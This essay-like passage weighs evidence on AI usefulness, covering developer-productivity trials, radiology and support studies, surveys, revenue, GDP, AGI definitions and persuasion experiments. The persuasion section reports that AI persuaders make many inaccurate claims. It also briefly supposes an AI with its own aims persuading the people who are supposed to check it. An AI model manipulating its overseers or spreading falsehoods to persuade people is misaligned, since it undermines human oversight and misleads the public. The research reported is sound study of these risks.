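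Earlier experiments had found large gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises several, including one in which programmers with AI were 55.8 per cent more productive at building a simple web server, and three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with AI completed 26 per cent more tasks. The less experienced developers gained the most. METR objected that a basic web server is unlike most programming and that models have probably seen many similar ones in training. It added that the number of finished changes can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces, a problem it avoided by defining the tasks before randomly assigning them. The results are still compatible, because AI has more to offer a beginner building something standard than an expert repairing something unusual.

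### Why the second trial broke down

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

| | Estimated change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

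Both of the later ranges include zero, so the second trial alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote that they did not trust the estimates, because more and more developers were declining to take part rather than work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

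Of the developers who did join, between 30 and 50 per cent told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Randomly choosing which tasks may be done with AI makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit. Suppose AI cuts the time by 5 per cent on half of a developer's tasks and by 90 per cent on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will measure a saving of 5 per cent, although AI is cutting the total time by nearly half. Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs can't easily tell how long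 the first one took.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks mattered. TFD found a time saving of 6 per cent across all the data, with 12 per cent on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5 per cent on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a saving of about 20 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because AI may save far more time on tasks like the one that takes 2 hours instead of 20 than on any task in the data. METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

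The refusals also show that many programmers like working with AI enough to turn down paid work without it. They don't prove that AI makes these programmers faster, because most people in the 2025 trial liked a tool that was slowing them down. Some said it made the work less tiring.

METR is considering other designs. It could assign developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. People would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, but these would be less like the work they normally do.

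### Customer support and breast screening

Gains are easier to measure where many people do similar work and the outcome is easy to count. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. An AI system suggested replies to customers, which the workers could use or ignore. The company introduced it to different people at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. This comparison is less reliable than one based on random assignment, because managers may have had reasons for the order. Workers with the system resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained around 30 per cent, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

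A demonstration of the AI system used in a Swedish breast-screening trial would be dull. The system gives each set of X-rays a risk score and marks suspicious areas. One radiologist then reads most of the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. Normally, two radiologists read them all. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) compares the two methods in about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to equal groups.

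| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Using AI did not increase false alarms, and the trial's interim results had already shown that it cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent.

The last row of the table needs careful interpretation. Random assignment means that about the same number of women in each group should have had cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. They probably found many of the AI group's extra cancers early, but some might never have caused harm, and finding those doesn't help the patient. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better guide to whether patients benefit, because it counts cancers that screening missed and that later became apparent.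 It was 12 per cent lower with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. So the trial gives good evidence that the system saves a lot of labour without missing more cancers, and weaker evidence that it makes screening better for patients. The first finding alone could justify using the system in a health service with too few radiologists.

### Asking people how much time they save

Trials are slow and expensive, so most published figures come from asking people. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half used it every day.

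To answer the question about time, a scientist has to imagine doing the same week's work without AI. METR's developers got a very similar question wrong by about 40 percentage points in 2025, even though they had just timed their own work. Scientists may be better judges, and the tools have improved a lot since then, so this doesn't show that AI saves them no time. Seven hours saved in a forty-hour week would suggest that AI has made science some 17 per cent more productive, but the scientists' answers can't support that claim. The answers are better evidence that many scientists find AI worth using, which their daily use also shows.

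Codreanu and colleagues also asked respondents about their backlog of untested hypotheses, which they could see for themselves. About 41 per cent said it had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that AI speeds up some stages of research and leaves scientists waiting at later ones, such as testing and checking. If that is right, a scientist may save seven hours at the desk without finishing an experiment any sooner.

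METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable their work had become. The difference matters because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of three days, even though the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

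Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. The sample wasn't representative, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. Answers to the different questions were moderately consistent, but they could still all be too high.

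AI companies use such surveys to judge whether their models are speeding up their own research. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR recommends asking managers about their teams' output, since managers may have a less personal view of it.

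Another method uses records of the work instead of the worker's opinion. METR (2026) has tested a version on the logs of its staff's conversations with coding agents:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

METR measured the denominator of this fraction by adding up the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. The numerator is much harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how long the same work would take without AI. Epoch AI used three AI models to make this estimate for changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of their working days, the engineers made changes that one experienced developer would need more than 24 hours to reproduce without AI, according to the models' estimates.

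That is strong evidence that engineers are producing more code, but the estimate is an upper limit on the time saved, because they wouldn't have done all of that work by hand.

### From more code to more finished software

A software company sells finished products, so its customers may never benefit when one programmer writes more code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of code, projects and meetings. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't. For example, if code output rose by 35 per cent at firms with AI and by 5 per cent at firms without it, they would attribute a gain of 30 percentage points to AI.

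| | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Changes submitted for review | +5% | +23% |

All the gains from agents were statistically significant, but only the second of the gains from assistants was. Neither tool led to a significant increase in finished work, which Chen and Stratton measured by counting completed tasks and projects. For agents, they could rule out a rise in output of more than 12 per cent. They also found no sign that firms were finishing the same number of tasks but making each one bigger.

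Much of the extra code got stuck in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass their tests. Suppose a team used to submit 100 changes a week, the most its reviewers could handle. If it now submits 123, it won't release any more software, and the queue will grow by 23 changes a week.

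The method works only if early adopters would have developed much like late ones without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long each firm took to complete steps such as security checks and legal approval. That is plausible, but early adopters may also have been better run. The figures are also averages for whole firms, including employees who hardly used the tools, so they will understate what a keen user gained. The gap between code and finished work is harder to attribute to differences between firms, because both come from the same firms.

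### Adoption and revenue

Adoption statistics count the people or firms that use AI, so they show how far it has spread but not how much its users gain from it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month may count the same as someone who works with an agent all day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) compiles several surveys and finds that individual use has generally risen, although some recent surveys of use at work show a decline.

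Records of conversations are more detailed. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched about 790,000 work-related chats to an American government database of the tasks in each occupation. In only 0.4 per cent of occupations, people used AI for at least three-quarters of the tasks. Anthropic had earlier estimated 4 per cent from its own users' conversations. The difference probably comes more from the data than from changes in the economy. The 2026 study had fewer conversations, so it had to use a different threshold. Its chats also came from people given free access to ChatGPT, some of them using models as old as GPT-3.5. In such records, a request counts as use even if the answer was useless.

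Revenue is a more demanding measure, because customers have to spend money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that AI is probably worth more to customers than they pay, since free competitors keep prices down. This argument is good for customers who renew after using a product for a year, but weaker for firms that are still running a trial or that bought subscriptions because their rivals did.

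Estimates of OpenAI's revenue depend heavily on how sales are counted. In September 2026 many outlets reported that its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) explained that this figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full. If a customer pays a partner $100 and the partner passes on $20, the same sale can count as $100 or $20. Without the adjustment, annualised revenue was about $50 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put it at much the same level two months later, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

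Two months of flat revenue at one company don't mean that AI has become less useful, because customers may have moved to a rival. In the spring, Todd had calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. That growth doesn't prove that AI had become eight times more useful, either.

Revenue also doesn't show whether the service is worth what it costs to provide. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Some of that money went on research into future models, so the company isn't necessarily losing money on each customer. But investors are helping to pay for the service, and some customers might not buy it at full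 cost.

### What national statistics can detect

AI has already raised American GDP, mostly through construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has added about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent if the accompanying stock market boom is included. The effect is small for such a large investment because GDP counts only what a country produces, and most of the money goes on imports. A $100 million data centre with $70 million of imported equipment adds only $30 million to GDP. It adds the same amount whether or not anybody finds a use for it, so this part of GDP reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure what users have gained.

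Usefulness at work should show up in productivity. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The Stanford lab tracks total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, and finds no break from the pattern of recent years.

The lab also combines 12 indicators of what it calls transformation, which means explosive growth in an economy where machines replace labour so well that building more of them is enough to keep growth going. As of May 2026, seven indicators showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Headlines about this count can mislead, because a technology could be extremely useful without bringing the economy close to transformation. One of the two strong indicators is also not clearly about AI. It tracks the share of income that goes to owners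 of capital, which was already rising long before ChatGPT.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found a clearer pattern in employment when it analysed payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew even in the most exposed occupations, by 1.1 per cent a year. The cause is disputed, and some economists think remote work explains the drop in junior hiring. A Danish study found a similar pattern by age but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Job losses are also an ambiguous measure of usefulness, because an employer may stop hiring juniors based on what it expects AI to do.

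Some benefits hardly appear in national statistics. If a free AI tutor helps a student, or the Swedish system finds a patient's cancer a year earlier, the student or patient gains a good deal, but measured output may not change.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies are the heaviest users of their own products, so they are a natural place to look for large gains. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview about 15 employees over 11 weeks in autumn 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate covers performance on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure.

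*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra progress, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice. Outsiders can't check this very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

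Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but progress had not significantly sped up. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains.

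Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work while progress stays on trend, if researchers would otherwise have slowed down as the remaining problems got harder. Something may also have changed within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less precise than the October report. The capability index is the better evidence because it measures the rate of progress, whereas an interview gives only one person's view of the causes. It doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, though, since two companies may use AI and measure progress differently.

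### Little usefulness or slow diffusion

Large gains on some tasks have so far gone together with small effects on the economy. One explanation is that the useful tasks are few. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the effect on American productivity over ten years with a short calculation:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

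Acemoglu put the share of tasks affected at 4.6 per cent and the saving on each at 14.4 per cent, which gives a gain of only about 0.66 per cent over the decade. He took the saving partly from an early version of the customer-support study, so he accepted that AI helps people who use it. The weak point is the share, which rested on judgements about what AI could do profitably, made before agents could complete a day's software work. If AI affected 20 per cent of tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, the same formula would give 6 per cent.

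In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. The spread of a technology through an economy, which economists call diffusion, has often been slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of electricity, which did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned their factories around it. The review queues that Chen and Stratton found are a small modern example. A firm could clear them by hiring reviewers, improving its tests or letting AI check routine changes, but each takes time and somebody's approval.

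The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects events to move much faster. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If they are right, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is a poor guide to the next few years, because a few companies could improve AI very quickly without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take that possibility seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The evidence from Anthropic can't settle this, since it comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

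The diffusion argument has its own weakness, because it can excuse almost any disappointing result. If a firm has gained nothing after a year, a defender of the argument can always say that the gains will come later. But the argument makes a different prediction from Acemoglu's. If organisations are the obstacle, firms that adopted agents early and changed how they review code should pull further ahead of the others each year in how much finished software they produce, not just how much code. If AI is useful for only a few tasks, their advantage should soon level off. A few more years of records like Chen and Stratton's, which cover firms that adopted at different times, could show which is happening.

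## When usefulness is the wrong measure of progress

A firm that wants its invoices matched can judge an AI system by its net benefit alone. But usefulness can mislead people who have other reasons for asking whether AI has made progress, such as a scientist who wants to know what a result explains, a forecaster who wants to know what it will lead to, or a safety evaluator who wants to know what a criminal could do with it.

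### Chapman's six sources of criteria

David Chapman's essay on Meaningness, the source of the dishwasher advertisement, argues that AI has never had a criterion of its own. Its researchers borrow criteria from six fields:

| Field | What it counts as progress |
|---|---|
| Science | New truths and broader explanations that survive experiments |
| Engineering | A practical solution to a well-understood problem, within limits on cost, safety and reliability |
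| Mathematics | Proofs that are true, interesting and explain why something holds |
| Philosophy | Convincing arguments about questions such as what knowledge is |
| Design | Something that works and that people like, for a problem nobody can define exactly |
| Spectacle | Drama and excitement that move an audience to act |

Chapman gives the example of a neural network that imitates the brain areas associated with eye movements and steers a robot's camera. This would make a good spectacle. A scientist would ask how well the network predicts where people or animals look, and whether a rival model predicts it better. An engineer would ask what the camera costs and how often it points the wrong way. Their assessments could easily differ, because a network that models the brain poorly may still steer a camera very well.

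Chapman thinks that none of the six can replace the rest. Engineering needs a well-defined problem, but AI researchers often work on problems like translation, where nobody can say what a perfect result would be. Science needs a hypothesis, so a score of 90 per cent on a task is an isolated fact until somebody finds out what produced it. A mathematician can prove that a program will eventually reach the right answer, even if the program would still be far from it after a trillion years on more processors than anyone could build. Researchers doing philosophy are tempted to argue for what they already believe. Early AI researchers, including Chapman, wrote programs that built labelled diagrams, called the diagrams "knowledge", and took this as progress in explaining the mind.

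Usefulness, as defined here, comes mostly from engineering and partly from design. Chapman would give scientific truth, the understanding that comes from design, and philosophical interest more weight than the field does, but accepts that people will weigh the six criteria differently.

That is a fair description of the field, but it lets researchers excuse a failure by changing the criterion. If a program fails as engineering, they can call it science, and if an experiment fails, they can say the program was only ever meant to be useful. Chapman objects to one version of this, in which researchers claim to have represented "knowledge" and then avoid awkward questions by saying they are just engineers. The objection applies whichever criterion they switch to, so researchers should name their criterion before they see the result.

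### GPT-3 before it was useful

Early work can matter long before anyone can use it. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, is a good test of this objection because people wrote down what they thought of it at the time.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during a neural network's training), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet. But a user could type a few solved anagrams followed by an unsolved one, and GPT-3 would often solve it. It could also do small sums, translate into English and answer the analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, all without the separate training for each task that earlier models had usually needed.

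The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". That July, Marginal Revolution's *The case against the import of GPT-3* printed an email from Agustin Lebron, who admired the feat of training such a large system but considered it "clearly a dead-end on the way to AGI". Lebron pointed out that the design was three years old and OpenAI had only made it bigger. The company's researchers had also written that they were near the limits of what they could train this way. Lebron offered to bet that such models would not "anytime soon" replace front-end developers, who program the parts of a website that visitors see.

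Others complained that GPT-3 had no use. *GPT-3 is blockchain* argued that people had used it to write fiction, chat-up lines and faulty database queries, but not to do anything they had always wanted and couldn't already do. A chatbot for depressed patients, for example, must never encourage suicide, so a developer would have to write code to interpret the patient's problem, choose a response and control the wording. By then, it would be about as easy to write the sentences by hand. The essay predicted that somebody would eventually find a marginal use, probably in correcting grammar. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model had a poor grasp of reality.

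The longest defence, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, conceded a surprising amount. It called GPT-3's design obsolete and its training "the dumbest way possible", but took these faults as good news, since a crude system leaves plenty of room for improvement. Its main evidence was a trend known as a scaling law:

prediction error is proportional to (computing power)^(−a)

Here a is a small positive number that researchers estimate from experiments. Under this law, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by the same proportion. If the first tenfold increase cuts it by 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase cuts it by 19 per cent and a thousandfold increase by 27 per cent. Researchers had fitted such curves to smaller models, and GPT-3's error was about what the curves predicted. The essay's writer had expected the curve to flatten before then and admitted surprise. GPT-3 had cost only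 about $5 million to train, so companies could afford to use much more computing power.

In *The Usefulness of GPT-3 Deserves The Virality*, Lou answers Lebron's point about jobs by arguing that a tool can reduce the number of workers in a profession without replacing the profession. Google can't do everything a librarian does, but people no longer ask librarians for the height of a mountain. The distinction is sound. Lou also cites a 15 per cent fall in American school librarian jobs in six years, but this is weak evidence of Google's effect, because those years followed a recession and schools had other reasons to cut staff.

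Lebron's "dead-end" claim has held up worst. OpenAI built ChatGPT from GPT-3's successors within three years, and training was nowhere near its supposed limit. xAI's Grok 3 took roughly 1,500 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, based on figures from *The Scaling Hypothesis* and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The bet about developers would have won for several years. Today agents do a large share of such programming, though people still direct them.

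The complaint that GPT-3 made things up has lasted much better, since some leading models still guess at more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly. The defenders were right about the trend, but *The Scaling Hypothesis* wrongly described GPT-3 as unlikely to start an arms race between companies. It also gave scale most of the credit for progress, whereas a good deal of the improvement in later models came from training on human feedback and from tools.

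The best reply to the objection is that a judgment about usefulness applies only to the time when it is made. A clinic that refused to let GPT-3 talk to patients in 2020 was right, and nothing that happened later changes that. The critics were wrong to use what GPT-3 couldn't yet do to predict what AI would be able to do later.

But it is also easy to excuse a system that isn't useful by calling it promising. SHRDLU was early work too, and it kept researchers hopeful for fifteen years without leading to a program that understood ordinary English. GPT-3 had two advantages that an observer could have noticed at the time. It did many tasks that nobody had built it to do, and its supporters had a curve that predicted how well the next model would perform, a prediction that could have turned out to be wrong.

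### The Riemann hypothesis

Some achievements are great even though no ordinary buyer would pay for them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

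Michael Rubinstein's computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirmed that two versions of the proof are correct, and few results could interest mathematicians more. Reading the first version at one line a second without a break would take 197 days, and reading the later one, which has 76,000 lines, would take 21 hours. The proof may still not explain why the hypothesis holds. A computer can check that every step is valid without giving anyone the feeling of having understood, and mathematicians will probably spend years trying to reach that understanding.

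The practical benefit is small. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is useful in encryption. Miller could prove that it always works only by assuming a generalised form of the hypothesis. Rubinstein's checks confirm that the new proof covers this form too, so the test is now known to always work. But programmers have long used a randomised version whose chance of error they can make as small as they like.

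Mathematicians are users too, as a defender of usefulness can point out. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they no longer need that assumption. This is a real benefit to a stated user on stated work, but we can't meaningfully compare it with the best alternative, because for 167 years the alternative was no proof at all. We could say that Claude saved mathematicians an unknown number of decades, but that wouldn't explain why they care about the proof.

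The proof is much better evidence about AI than an ordinary demonstration, because nobody has to trust Anthropic about whether it is correct. But Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). One success also doesn't show how often Claude fails on problems of similar difficulty, or whether it will handle routine office work well, such as asking the office manager about two extra chairs.

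### When usefulness changes but the model does not

If a vendor cuts the price of a system from $3 a job to $1, a firm that saves $2.50 a job by using it goes from losing 50 cents a job to gaining $1.50, even though the model hasn't changed.

Better software around a model can have the same effect. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate on professional tasks by five points when it changed the model's scaffold and prompts. Users can also change their habits. An invoice system that always fails on handwriting becomes dependable once staff learn to keep handwritten invoices away from it. Usefulness can also fall while a model stays the same. GPT-3 could do everything today that it did in 2020, but hardly anyone would choose it over a current model.

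The cause of a gain in usefulness doesn't matter to the buyer, who benefits from a price cut as much as from a more capable model. However, growing sales or savings don't prove that models are becoming more capable. Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, for example by running last year's model at this year's price and in this year's scaffold, so that only the model differs.

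Usefulness is also a poor guide to how general a machine is. The Swedish breast-screening system only reads X-rays, yet it saves radiologists a lot of work. Thousands of such machines could in principle automate most of an economy's work, even if none of them could learn a new job. This matters for definitions of AGI based on its economic effect, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter.

### Defining AGI by abilities or by economic effect

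Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose a definition that does not mention work. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. To make this measurable, they start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistics on how people's scores in different mental tests vary together. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, worth 10 points each:

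| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A harder test requires the system to work out an unstated sorting rule using only feedback on whether each guess is right. One memory test checks whether an assistant keeps following a user's corrections over time without a reminder. Both models scored zero for storing memories.

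Hendrycks and colleagues write that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that the score doesn't directly predict automation. That distinction is the best argument for their approach. If a government banned AI accountants, the economic effect of AI would shrink, but no system would become less intelligent. The definition also keeps its meaning when people change jobs, separates one general machine from a thousand narrow ones, and gives engineers some idea of what to fix.

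The total score can hide a serious gap, because strengths in other abilities offset it. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 per cent, but an employee who forgot every morning what they had learned the day before would struggle to keep most jobs. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and an accountant's employer would value mathematics far more than hearing. A deeper worry is that these ten groups describe how abilities vary among people. Machines may combine abilities quite differently, so a good score on one test may be weaker evidence of related skills in a machine than in a person.

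*How to test for artificial general intelligence* argues that the test should measure economically useful work, because developers mostly want systems that can do such work rather than systems that fool judges. That is a good reason to measure work, but a weaker reason to call the result general intelligence, because a collection of narrow machines can do well on a test of work.

Whether today's systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that they already do because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but those based on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions couldn't settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author did all the scoring, mostly from 2024 and 2025 sources, so the individual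 verdicts may not hold for newer systems. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also notes that researchers disagree about what AGI is, and argues that the field should not organise itself around it.

The cognitive definition is better for judging whether a machine has general intelligence, because its tests are about intelligence. Its total score is nearly irrelevant to predicting what will happen to jobs.

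### Persuasion as a dangerous ability

A safety evaluator has to know what a system could do to people, even if no honest customer would pay for it. This includes how convincing the system can be.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people as persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers gave the human persuaders large cash prizes. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

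| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13–14 |

The AI seems to have won by delivering more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers forced the AI to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants rated this slower AI 7.5 points more humanlike, although it was less persuasive. A Turing test would therefore have ranked the two versions in the wrong order for anyone worried about influence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* similarly found that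 participants took 53 per cent of its human persuaders for AIs, but that this made no difference to how often participants were persuaded.

Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured the accuracy problem on a larger scale, with 76,977 participants and 466,769 checkable claims. It compared the average version of its AI persuaders with the versions that combined the most effective models, instructions and training:

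| | Average | Most persuasive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation for the average version and 6.6 for the most persuasive versions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

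These results don't mean that a chatbot can talk anybody into anything. The participants were paid, and few people would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a machine. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who talked to professional canvassers about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

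Usefulness can partly measure these dangers, because a political campaign that wants votes is a user, and so is a fraudster. An evaluator can measure how much the system helps them, and evaluators do this when they compare what a person can do with and without AI. But they have to treat the user's gain as somebody else's loss, and some dangers have no user at all. Hackenburg and colleagues mention an AI with aims of its own that persuades the people who are supposed to check it.

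Evaluators also have to interpret results differently. A success rate of one in ten would be too low for the invoice firm, but it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Testing a model as released can also underestimate the danger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* took a small, freely available model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

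### Proposals for several tests

If every criterion leaves something out, an obvious response is to use several. In August 2026 *Science* published "The next Turing tests", by José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, explains that they would stop asking whether a machine can imitate, match or replace a person, and look at three things instead:

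- Diversity is whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. There is no single ladder from stupid to superhuman.
- Partnership is whether people become more capable by working with the system, or come to depend on it and lose their skills.
- Systemicity is whether using the system is good for society overall, including people who never touch it.

The Swedish screening system shows how the three could differ. It might suit its role very well, because it works alongside radiologists who make the final decision. It might still do badly on partnership if reading fewer X-rays makes young radiologists worse at reading them. Judging its systemicity would mean weighing the saved labour against the possibility that screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm.

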